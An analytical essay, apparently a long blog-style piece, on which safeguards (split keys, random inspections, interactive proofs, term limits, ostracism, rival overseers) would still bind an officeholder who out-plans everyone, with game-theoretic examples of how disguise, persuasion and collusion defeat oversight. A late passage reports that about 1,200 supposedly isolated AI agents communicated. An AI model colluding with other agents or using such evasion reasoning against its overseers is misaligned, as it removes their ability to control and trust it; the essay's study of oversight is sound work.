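The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and asks whether some set of answers satisfies them all. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that any method for solving it must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. OpenAI's AI refuted this by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)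 on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch.

Ten years earlier, Fortnow had discussed a stronger version of the hypothesis in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in it but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon, and it was disproved along with the original.

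Researchers have already used the new method to design theoretical attacks on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind two US encryption standards. The method doesn't help with every hard problem, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities (the traveling salesman problem). In November, Anthropic published a separate attack, which would need a quantum computer, on related problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that this attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, and wants more codes built on different mathematics so that one discovery cannot break them all. Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, according to Otto's *Anthropic's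 quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026).

People believe hardness assumptions partly because many experts have tried to find a fast method and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives this as one reason to believe several of these assumptions, but notes that it is not mathematical evidence. The experts' failure is an even weaker guide to what somebody much better than all of them could do. The protection of a single share in Shamir's scheme does not depend on anyone having failed to break it.

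### Inspections nobody can predict

Suppose an official gains 100 from each rigged contract that goes unnoticed. If an inspector catches the fraud, the official gets nothing from the contract and pays a penalty of 400. With a chance *q* of inspection, rigging a contract is worth on average

(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × 400 = 100 − 500*q*.

This is negative once *q* exceeds 20 percent. If the official could keep the 100 even after being caught, the threshold would be 25 percent.

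A brilliant official can choose the best moment to cheat only if some moments are safer than others. An inspector who rolls a ten-sided die after each contract is signed, and inspects on a 1, 2 or 3, makes every contract equally risky to rig. The official loses 50 on average by rigging any of them. If the inspector came every Monday instead, even a dull official would notice that the other four working days were safe.

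Inspectors who make up a random schedule in their heads tend to avoid repeats, so a sharp official may guess that an inspection on Tuesday makes one on Wednesday unlikely. Many computer programs produce "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, and someone who worked out both could predict every inspection. Rolling a fair die avoids both problems, as long as nobody can see or tamper with the roll.

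The calculation also assumes that inspectors find the fraud whenever they look. If they detect only half of the rigged contracts they inspect, they have to inspect more than 40 percent of all contracts to deter rigging. If they detect one in ten, rigging still pays even when they inspect every contract. The die only makes the timing of inspections unpredictable. Cleverness still matters a lot, because a better planner can hide a fraud better.

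Inspectors also have to check more contracts when the gain from fraud is larger. If a fraud would bring in 10,000 and the penalty stayed at 400, they would have to check more than 96 percent of contracts. Like any deterrent, random inspection fails against someone who does not fear the penalty.

Random inspection works best against small abuses that somebody has to repeat. If inspectors check 30 percent of contracts and never miss a fraud, an official has a 70 percent chance of getting away with one rigged contract but only about a 3 percent chance of getting away with ten. An official who needs to succeed only once, for instance in launching a missile, might accept a 70 percent chance.

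An inspection rate high enough to deter everyone turns up no fraud, so budget officials may propose cutting the rate.

### Questioning someone who knows everything

Overseers sometimes have to rely on an expert for an answer they cannot work out themselves. Computer scientists study this through interactive proofs, in which a questioner with limited time and a source of random numbers tests a "prover" who may have unlimited intelligence and may be lying. The questions must let an honest prover succeed and make a liar very likely to fail.

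Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example in the 1980s. It uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic, or essentially the same, if renaming the points of one produces the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by giving the right renaming. Showing that they differ seems to require ruling out every renaming, and for graphs of 30 points there are about 2.7 × 10³² of those. (Good software can settle most such cases with shortcuts, so the example is mainly useful for its method.)

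The prover claims that the two graphs differ, and the questioner tests the claim in rounds:

1. The questioner flips a coin in private to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The questioner renames its points at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs really differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, each produces exactly the same scrambled versions equally often, so the picture contains no trace of the coin flip. The liar can only guess, and has a one in two chance of being right. The chance of surviving 20 rounds is

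(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. Greater intelligence does not improve it.

The test works only if the questioner keeps the coin and any reflection of it hidden, and treats a failure as final. A liar who could retake the test after each failure would pass after about a million attempts on average.

Interactive proofs can settle far more than questions about graphs. In 1990 Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that a single prover can convince a questioner of the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long it took. The memory needed must grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such problems include working out who would win certain board games if both sides played perfectly.

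### Two provers in separate rooms

Police question suspects separately so that neither can adjust a story to fit the other's. The same precaution lets a questioner check longer and more complicated claims.

Suppose two provers claim to have colored a map with three colors so that no neighboring regions match, but no such coloring exists. The questioner picks a border at random and asks the first prover the color of one of the two regions beside it. The questioner asks the second prover about either the same region or the region across the border, with equal probability. Answers about the same region must match, and answers about neighboring regions must differ.

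A single prover who heard both questions could always give two answers that fit together, such as "red" twice for the same region or "red" and "blue" for neighbors. When two provers are separated, neither knows what the other was asked, so each has to answer as if from a table of colors fixed beforehand. Since the map cannot be colored correctly, either the two tables differ on some region or they give two neighbors the same color.

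On a map with 100 borders, the questioner has at least a one in 400 chance of hitting such a flaw in each round. The liars' chance of surviving 6,000 rounds is below one in a million.

With a map this small, the questioner could just ask for the whole coloring and check it. Separate provers become useful when the table is too long for anyone to read. Random checks of such a table would almost never find a lone bad border, so the provers have to use an encoding that spreads any flaw across much of the table. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls proving with László Babai and Carsten Lund that several provers can convince a questioner of claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long.

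Computer scientists strongly believe that one prover could not do this for all such claims, but they have not proved it. In 2026 researchers found the first proof that several provers can do more than a single prover can in an artificial setting, where everyone can consult the same outside source of answers.

The two provers can share a motive and rehearse together beforehand, as long as they cannot communicate once the questions begin. This is a much weaker requirement than the independence that two-person rules and Madison's branches of government need, but it can be hard to enforce against clever people. For example, if the questioner waits for the first prover's answer before questioning the second, the first can signal to the second by how long they pause.

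### Where the guarantees end

These tests work only on claims with an exact meaning, such as "these two graphs differ." They can't settle whether an emergency justifies postponing an election. Even an exact claim may rest on false facts. An interactive proof could establish that a ministry's accounts follow correctly from its receipts, but not that the receipts are genuine.

A precise rule can also leave out something important. Suppose every contract must attract three bids, and an official arranges for all three to come from companies owned by the same friend. Inspectors who check only the number of bids will find full compliance. Someone better at planning is likely to find more of these gaps. Checking each of Augustus's powers perfectly would not have helped the Romans much either, because no rule limited how many powers one man could hold at once.

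The proofs also assume an overseer who carries out the test honestly. Suppose one questioner in 100 would reveal the coin flips, for a bribe or because the prover had persuaded them that the test was unfair. A liar's chance of passing is then about one in 100 rather than one in a million. Another 20 rounds would reduce the chance of lucky guessing to about one in a trillion but would not change the risk from the questioner.

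Persuasion is a problem for secret sharing too. If any three of five shares reveal the secret, a person who holds one must persuade two of the other four holders. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of giving in, the person succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Requiring all five shares would lower that to less than 1 percent, but the owner would lose the secret if a single share went missing. As with pairs of missile officers, the improvement depends on the holders deciding independently, and a very persuasive person would look for an argument that convinces all of them at once.

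An officeholder who chooses the overseers may not need to persuade anyone. In Shamir's example, signing a company check takes three shares. The company can issue new shares as executives join, so someone who controlled that process could issue three to themselves. Shamir also suggests giving the president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, which would let the president sign any check alone.

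## Which safeguards would bind an officeholder who can out-plan everyone else?

Some people want to create much better planners. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want humanity to halt the race to build superintelligent AI and invest in making some people more intelligent. They think such an AI would kill everyone unless its builders first solved problems that today's researchers are nowhere near solving, and that cleverer researchers might solve them. They make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These researchers would be "one or two steps beyond" Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and would need years or decades for the work. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would succeed.

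### Would cleverer people still be trustworthy?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a major "human alignment" problem with modestly enhanced people, because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI that sounds friendly may have nothing like human motives. They do expect the usual problem that members of a group may put their own interests before the job, but they think it is manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They grant that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab.

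Requiring altruism brings back the problem of selecting the right candidate, since a selfish one would also try to look altruistic. If selection fails, the public has to rely on the slow pace and the institution to limit harm.

Some critics argue that it is inconsistent to be terrified of machines smarter than people but comfortable with vastly smarter humans who still have ordinary drives for status. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that natural selection made status one of the main things people pursue, and cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that status explains a huge portion of human activity. Enhancing people's intelligence would leave that drive in place and make them better at satisfying it.

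The critics disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares partly because they picture a much bigger jump in intelligence than the two propose. People also seek prestige by the standards of their own culture, so a brilliant scientist may be content with prizes. But since everyone who has ever seized a country had ordinary human emotions, an officeholder's having them is limited comfort.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests choosing people with long careers of helping others, a good understanding of their own minds, and friends and relatives who speak well of them. The essay argues that people who understand their own minds better can keep their values steadier. It also says that most people's values are unstable when they first gain power, and that selecting people this way still means trusting someone to be good. A commenter on the essay would add a record of keeping promises to their own disadvantage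 when they expected no reward. Such a record is harder to fake than an interview, but it only shows how a person behaved before having much power.

Another answer is to enhance the overseers as well. The blogger tsvibt, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that if enhancement were widely available, the majority who hold rule-breakers in check would become more capable too. If only a few people had it, they might escape regulation, whether they were bad from the start or became bad later.

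Any new technology is likely to reach a few people first. Enhancing people gradually would help, because the first enhanced group would be only a little ahead of its overseers and could later help oversee the second. But the gap between the newest group and the general public would keep growing, and the public would depend on the people in between to report honestly.

### Five questions to ask of a safeguard

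Suppose that one of these people reached a powerful post and wanted more power. Call anyone who foresees and plans markedly better than the overseers a strategically superior officeholder, or "the planner" for short. Five questions help to show how much the planner's lead would weaken a safeguard:

1. Does it block the harmful act or only deter it? Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught, which a better planner can reduce.
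2. Can the planner amend the rule, or find a reading of it that nobody expected?
3. Can the planner choose, persuade or replace the other people involved?
4. Do overseers have to understand the plan in order to stop it?
5. Is there time to react once they see what is happening?

A safeguard that depends on overseers understanding a plan can be much weaker against a better planner. Suppose an ordinary schemer's plan takes ten steps, and overseers have a 20 percent chance of recognizing each one for what it is. The plan goes unrecognized about 11 percent of the time. A better planner might need only five steps and disguise each so well that the chance drops to 5 percent, in which case the plan goes unrecognized 77 percent of the time. Disguise doesn't help against a lock, which stays shut whether or not anybody has worked out why someone wants it open.

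| Safeguard | Blocks or deters? | Can the planner rewrite it? | Can the planner work on the other people? | Must overseers understand the plan? | Time to react? | Strength lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split keys | Blocks | Only by controlling who gets new keys | Yes, if the planner can reach the keyholders | No, they can simply refuse | Yes, nothing happens without them | Least |
| Narrow powers | Blocks whatever the office cannot do | Only by gaining more powers | Partly, by influencing other offices | No, but they must notice added powers | Yes, if each addition needs approval | Little |
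| Expiry, with renewal controlled by others | Blocks, if the power really stops | No | Yes, those who vote on renewal | No | Yes, everyone knows the date | Little |
| Expiry, with renewal controlled by the planner's allies | Barely deters | Yes | Yes, they are already allies | No, but they have no wish to act | Yes, but nobody uses it | Nearly all |
| Compartments | Block access, but not clever guesses | Yes, if the planner sets permissions | Yes, by getting colleagues to talk | No | No, nobody can take a secret back | Some |
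| Random inspections | Deter | Yes, if the planner sets the budget | Yes, the inspectors | Yes, they have to recognize a fraud | Only for repeated, smaller abuses | Much |
| A partner in the room | Blocks | Seldom | Yes, the two work side by side | Yes, unless the task is routine | Seconds | Much, on unfamiliar work |
| A removal vote without charges | Blocks further use of the office | Only by changing the law | Yes, voters and rivals | No | Only before the planner controls the vote | Some |
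| Courts | Mostly deter | Yes, by argument | Yes, through appointments | Usually | Often too little | Most |
| Checkers the planner appoints | Deter | Often | Yes, by hiring and firing | Yes | Little, since the planner can fire them first | Most |
| Informal norms | Deter | Yes, there is no text | Yes, anyone | Yes, people must agree that it is a breach | Seldom | Most |

Nobody has tried any of these safeguards on an officeholder who can out-plan everyone else, so every verdict in the last column is an inference. The verdict on split keys is the best supported, because mathematicians have proved part of it. The verdicts on expiry, courts and appointed checkers extrapolate from cases where ordinary presidents tried to escape those safeguards. The verdicts on narrow powers and informal norms rest mostly on reasoning.

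### Keys and narrow offices

An officeholder who holds one share of a properly split secret cannot work out the rest, however clever they are. They need the cooperation of the other keyholders, who can keep refusing even if they can't win the argument.

Extra keys help much less against someone who is very persuasive. Suppose a lock needs all five keys, and the planner, who has one, can raise the chance that each of the other four keyholders gives in from 30 percent to 90 percent. If they decide independently, the planner's chance of success rises from under 1 percent to 66 percent. Keeping the planner away from the keyholders then does more good than adding a sixth key. An institution could keep the keyholders' names from the planner, forbid private contact, and require a public request followed by a waiting period.

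A planner may also be able to arrange events so that the keyholders want to agree. Someone who wants emergency powers can let a crisis develop until refusing looks irresponsible. Split keys are therefore safest for acts that are almost never necessary, such as starting a nuclear war. They are weaker where delay could be a disaster, because the keyholders can't treat refusal as the safe choice.

Limiting an office to narrow powers also works well against a superior planner. A fisheries minister with no soldiers cannot order troops into the capital, however good the minister's foresight. But the planner can use a small power to get a larger one, and is likely to see before anyone else which small power matters. Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, when the job looked mainly administrative. He used it to place supporters throughout the party, and their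 support helped him defeat more famous rivals. Designers should therefore be most careful with powers over appointments, budgets and the rules themselves, even when those powers look routine.

The officeholder could also collect several modest powers, as Augustus did. Limiting how many powers one person may hold is easier than judging each request for a new one. If the law bars anyone from holding more than one of ten listed powers, a clerk can check compliance by counting.

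Narrowing an officeholder's formal powers does less to limit their influence when other people have to rely on their advice. A government could restrict the enhanced researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine to proposing AI designs, and let someone else decide whether to build them. But if the people deciding can't understand the designs, they will have to either trust the researchers or reject every proposal. A dishonest team could then get its way without exceeding its authority.

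### When a clock is enough

An expiry date can limit power even if nobody discovers a plot. A code that stops working at midnight ends its holder's access automatically. But a president's power ends with the term only if soldiers and officials stop taking the old president's orders. Many people have to do this at about the same time, which is easier when everyone knows the date.

Someone other than the officeholder also has to control whether the term is renewed. Presidents have succeeded in about two-thirds of recorded attempts to stay past their term limits, usually by changing the rules through bodies they dominated. A better planner would presumably start earlier, choose the legislators and judges who would later rule on an extension, and prepare an obedient successor in case they refused.

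Frequent renewals help only if the voters are prepared to refuse. If an officeholder has a 90 percent chance of winning each vote, the chance of winning ten in a row is about 35 percent. If the officeholder can raise the chance of winning each vote to 99 percent, the chance of winning all ten is about 90 percent. A ban on renewal avoids this problem.

A fixed term can only protect against plans that take longer than the term. A two-year term would hinder someone who needs four years to take over the courts, but not someone who can do it in 18 months. Enhancement might let officeholders plan faster, so terms that are short enough for today's politicians might be too long for enhanced ones.

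### Safeguards that depend on judgment

Courts would probably lose much of their strength, because a judge has to decide what a rule means and whether somebody broke it. The officeholder can choose a course that the wording seems to allow, give good reasons for it and time it so that the ruling comes too late. A president could also help choose the judges. But courts do better when the question is simple. A clever official has less room to argue about whether they may impose a particular tax than about whether they are a danger to democracy. The US Supreme Court stopped the emergency tariffs by ruling that one statute did not authorize them, without having to guess what the president was planning.

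Checkers appointed by the officeholder are a weaker safeguard. A planner will pick people who are easily satisfied or too busy to look closely, and need not pick anyone corrupt. Ordinary presidents already fire inspectors, so defeating this safeguard takes no special skill, though a planner might do it more quietly. Letting an opposition party or a lottery choose the checkers would remove the easiest way to defeat it, but the checkers would still have to recognize a well-hidden abuse.

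Unlike written rules, informal norms have no text in which to find a loophole, so people can object to something that feels wrong even if nobody thought to forbid it. But they have to agree that it is wrong, and the officeholder can offer each group a different innocent explanation. Norms also weaken when people see someone break them and prosper, so they work better alongside a safeguard than in place of one.

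Requiring a second person in the room would only partly constrain an officeholder who can out-plan everyone else. The second person is still useful when both follow a checklist, but on unfamiliar work they have to approve steps they don't understand or stop nearly everything. Random inspections and limits on who can see which documents are also somewhat weaker, because the officeholder can hide fraud better and infer more from the documents they are allowed to see.

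Athenians could vote to exile a citizen by ostracism, without a trial and without having to work out what he was planning. Once a year they decided whether to hold an ostracism. If they agreed, they voted about two months later, and if enough people voted, the person with the most votes had to leave for ten years but kept his property.

Themistocles, who had led the Athenians' defense against Persia, went into exile this way by about 471 BC. Thucydides (1914), in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, calls him the best judge in a sudden crisis and the best "prophet of the future", so he is about as close as ancient history offers to an officeholder who can out-plan everyone else. He evidently failed to foresee or prevent his own removal. In a well near the Acropolis, archaeologists have found 190 pieces of pottery on which only about 14 people had written his name. His enemies may have prepared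 them to hand out to voters, though a seller could also have made them for citizens who couldn't write.

A country that dismisses a brilliant planner has to think about who will hire that person next. The vote removed Themistocles from Athens but left him just as able. He later went to the court of the Persian king, who made him governor of a district worth fifty talents a year, partly because Themistocles had given him hope of conquering Greece. According to Thucydides, Themistocles died of disease, though there was a story that he poisoned himself because he couldn't keep his promises to the king.

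### Setting equals against each other

If ordinary overseers cannot keep up with the officeholder, perhaps an equally able person can. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests enhancing people in groups, partly so that there is never a single superhuman who might go off in a strange direction. This applies Madison's idea that rival ambitions check each other to a new problem, the gap in ability between an officeholder and ordinary overseers. The rival can spot a disguised move and explain it to everyone else.

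But rivals can also cooperate against the people they are supposed to protect. Plutarch (1914) says in *Nicias* that ostracism ended this way. In about 417 BC two leading politicians, Nicias and Alcibiades, were feuding so bitterly that the Athenians were expected to banish one of them. A lesser politician named Hyperbolus encouraged the feud, hoping to become a match for whichever rival remained. Nicias and Alcibiades met secretly, combined their supporters and got Hyperbolus banished instead. The public was amused at first, then annoyed at having wasted the procedure on such a man, and never used it again.

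Plutarch wrote about 500 years later and admits that another ancient author named a different rival in place of Nicias. If the story is broadly right, the vote failed because the safeguard depended on the two biggest factions voting against each other. Neither man had to break a rule. Two years later Alcibiades persuaded the Athenians to invade Sicily over Nicias's opposition, and the expedition ended in disaster.

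Able people may also be better at keeping such a bargain. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, grouped British university students by their scores on a puzzle test, without telling them how the groups were chosen. Pairs within each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Each player received 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat received 50 and the other player 12. After each round, the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another.

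Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, the higher-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower-scoring group only about 40 percent. Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether cooperating felt right, so the higher-scoring students were not noticeably kinder. The lower-scoring students more often cheated just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but ruined a profitable arrangement.

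When the chance of another round was only 50 percent, so that games lasted two rounds on average, cooperation was mostly low in both groups. The payoffs help to explain why. One strategy is to always cheat. Another is to cooperate until the partner cheats, and then cheat from that point on. If the game lasts four rounds on average, the second strategy does better as long as there is more than a 16 percent chance that the partner is also using it. If the game lasts two rounds on average, that chance has to be above 38 percent. Brief or uncertain partnerships therefore make collusion harder even for clever people, which is an argument for rotating able rivals.

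The participants were students playing for about £20, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds far above the normal range of ability. Cooperation in the game also hurt no third party. But the game measured the skill of giving up a small gain now to preserve a larger one, and two plotters would need the same skill.

Knowing who is cleverer can also make people treat each other worse. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) told some players how their test scores compared with their partners'. Players who learned that they were the abler one cooperated less, and the weaker player was the victim more often. In another game, the players had to agree on who would get the larger payoff. Abler players tried to force their preferred outcome when the other player would still get 25 points, but gave way more readily when the other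 would get only 12. The researchers suspect that weaker players resist harder when they have more to lose, and that abler players expect this.

Neither experiment let able players team up against less able ones, so we can only infer that enhanced rivals would side with each other against ordinary overseers. The inference is plausible because the rivals might have grown up together, could follow each other's reasoning, and might each find the overseers unreliable partners.

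Separating the rivals would help, but separation can fail without the overseers knowing. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR published an investigation that found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Having more rivals can make a plot less attractive, but only if the plot needs all of them. Suppose a successful plot is worth 60, split equally, and exposing it earns a reward of 15. Two plotters would get 30 each and three would get 20, so everyone gains by keeping quiet. Five would get 12 each, so any of them would do better by exposing the others. But if two of the five are enough, they can leave out the other three and still get 30 each, and the other three are a safeguard only if they notice the plot.

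Rivals are therefore more promising as critics than as keyholders. One able critic who publishes a short explanation of what a colleague is doing can help everyone else understand it better, even if the other rivals stay silent. If the same rivals hold the only keys, they can defeat the safeguard by agreeing among themselves. It would be safer to leave at least one key with ordinary people who are free to refuse whatever they don't understand.

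### Armies, money and luck

The argument so far may overstate how much planning ability matters. Even a brilliant person may get nowhere without soldiers, money or allies, and a general with a loyal army needs only an adequate plan. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the better legal position but still lost to a chief executive whose staff and biggest investor wanted him back.

Luck also limits what a better plan can do. Suppose a takeover requires winning four separate gambles, and an ordinary schemer has an even chance at each. About 6 percent of such attempts succeed. A planner who raises the odds of each gamble to 80 percent succeeds 41 percent of the time, which is far more often but still less than half the time. If there are 20 ordinary schemers for every brilliant one, ordinary schemers will carry out most of the successful takeovers. A brilliant planner could succeed more often by waiting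 for better odds, but waiting gives rivals time to act.

No recorded person has had the planning advantage imagined here. Themistocles and Augustus were exceptional, but their opponents could understand what they were doing and sometimes beat them. It is also unclear whether enhancement would produce such an advantage. Biologists would probably try to raise whatever intelligence tests measure, and some people who follow the field suspect that strategic judgment depends heavily on other traits, so an enhanced mathematician might be no better than a city councillor at predicting how a committee will vote.

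If such a lead did appear, the ranking of safeguards could also be wrong in the other direction. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that proving a system secure means anticipating every possible attack. Ordinary people would have compiled the list of attacks on split keys, and someone who plans far better might think of one they missed.
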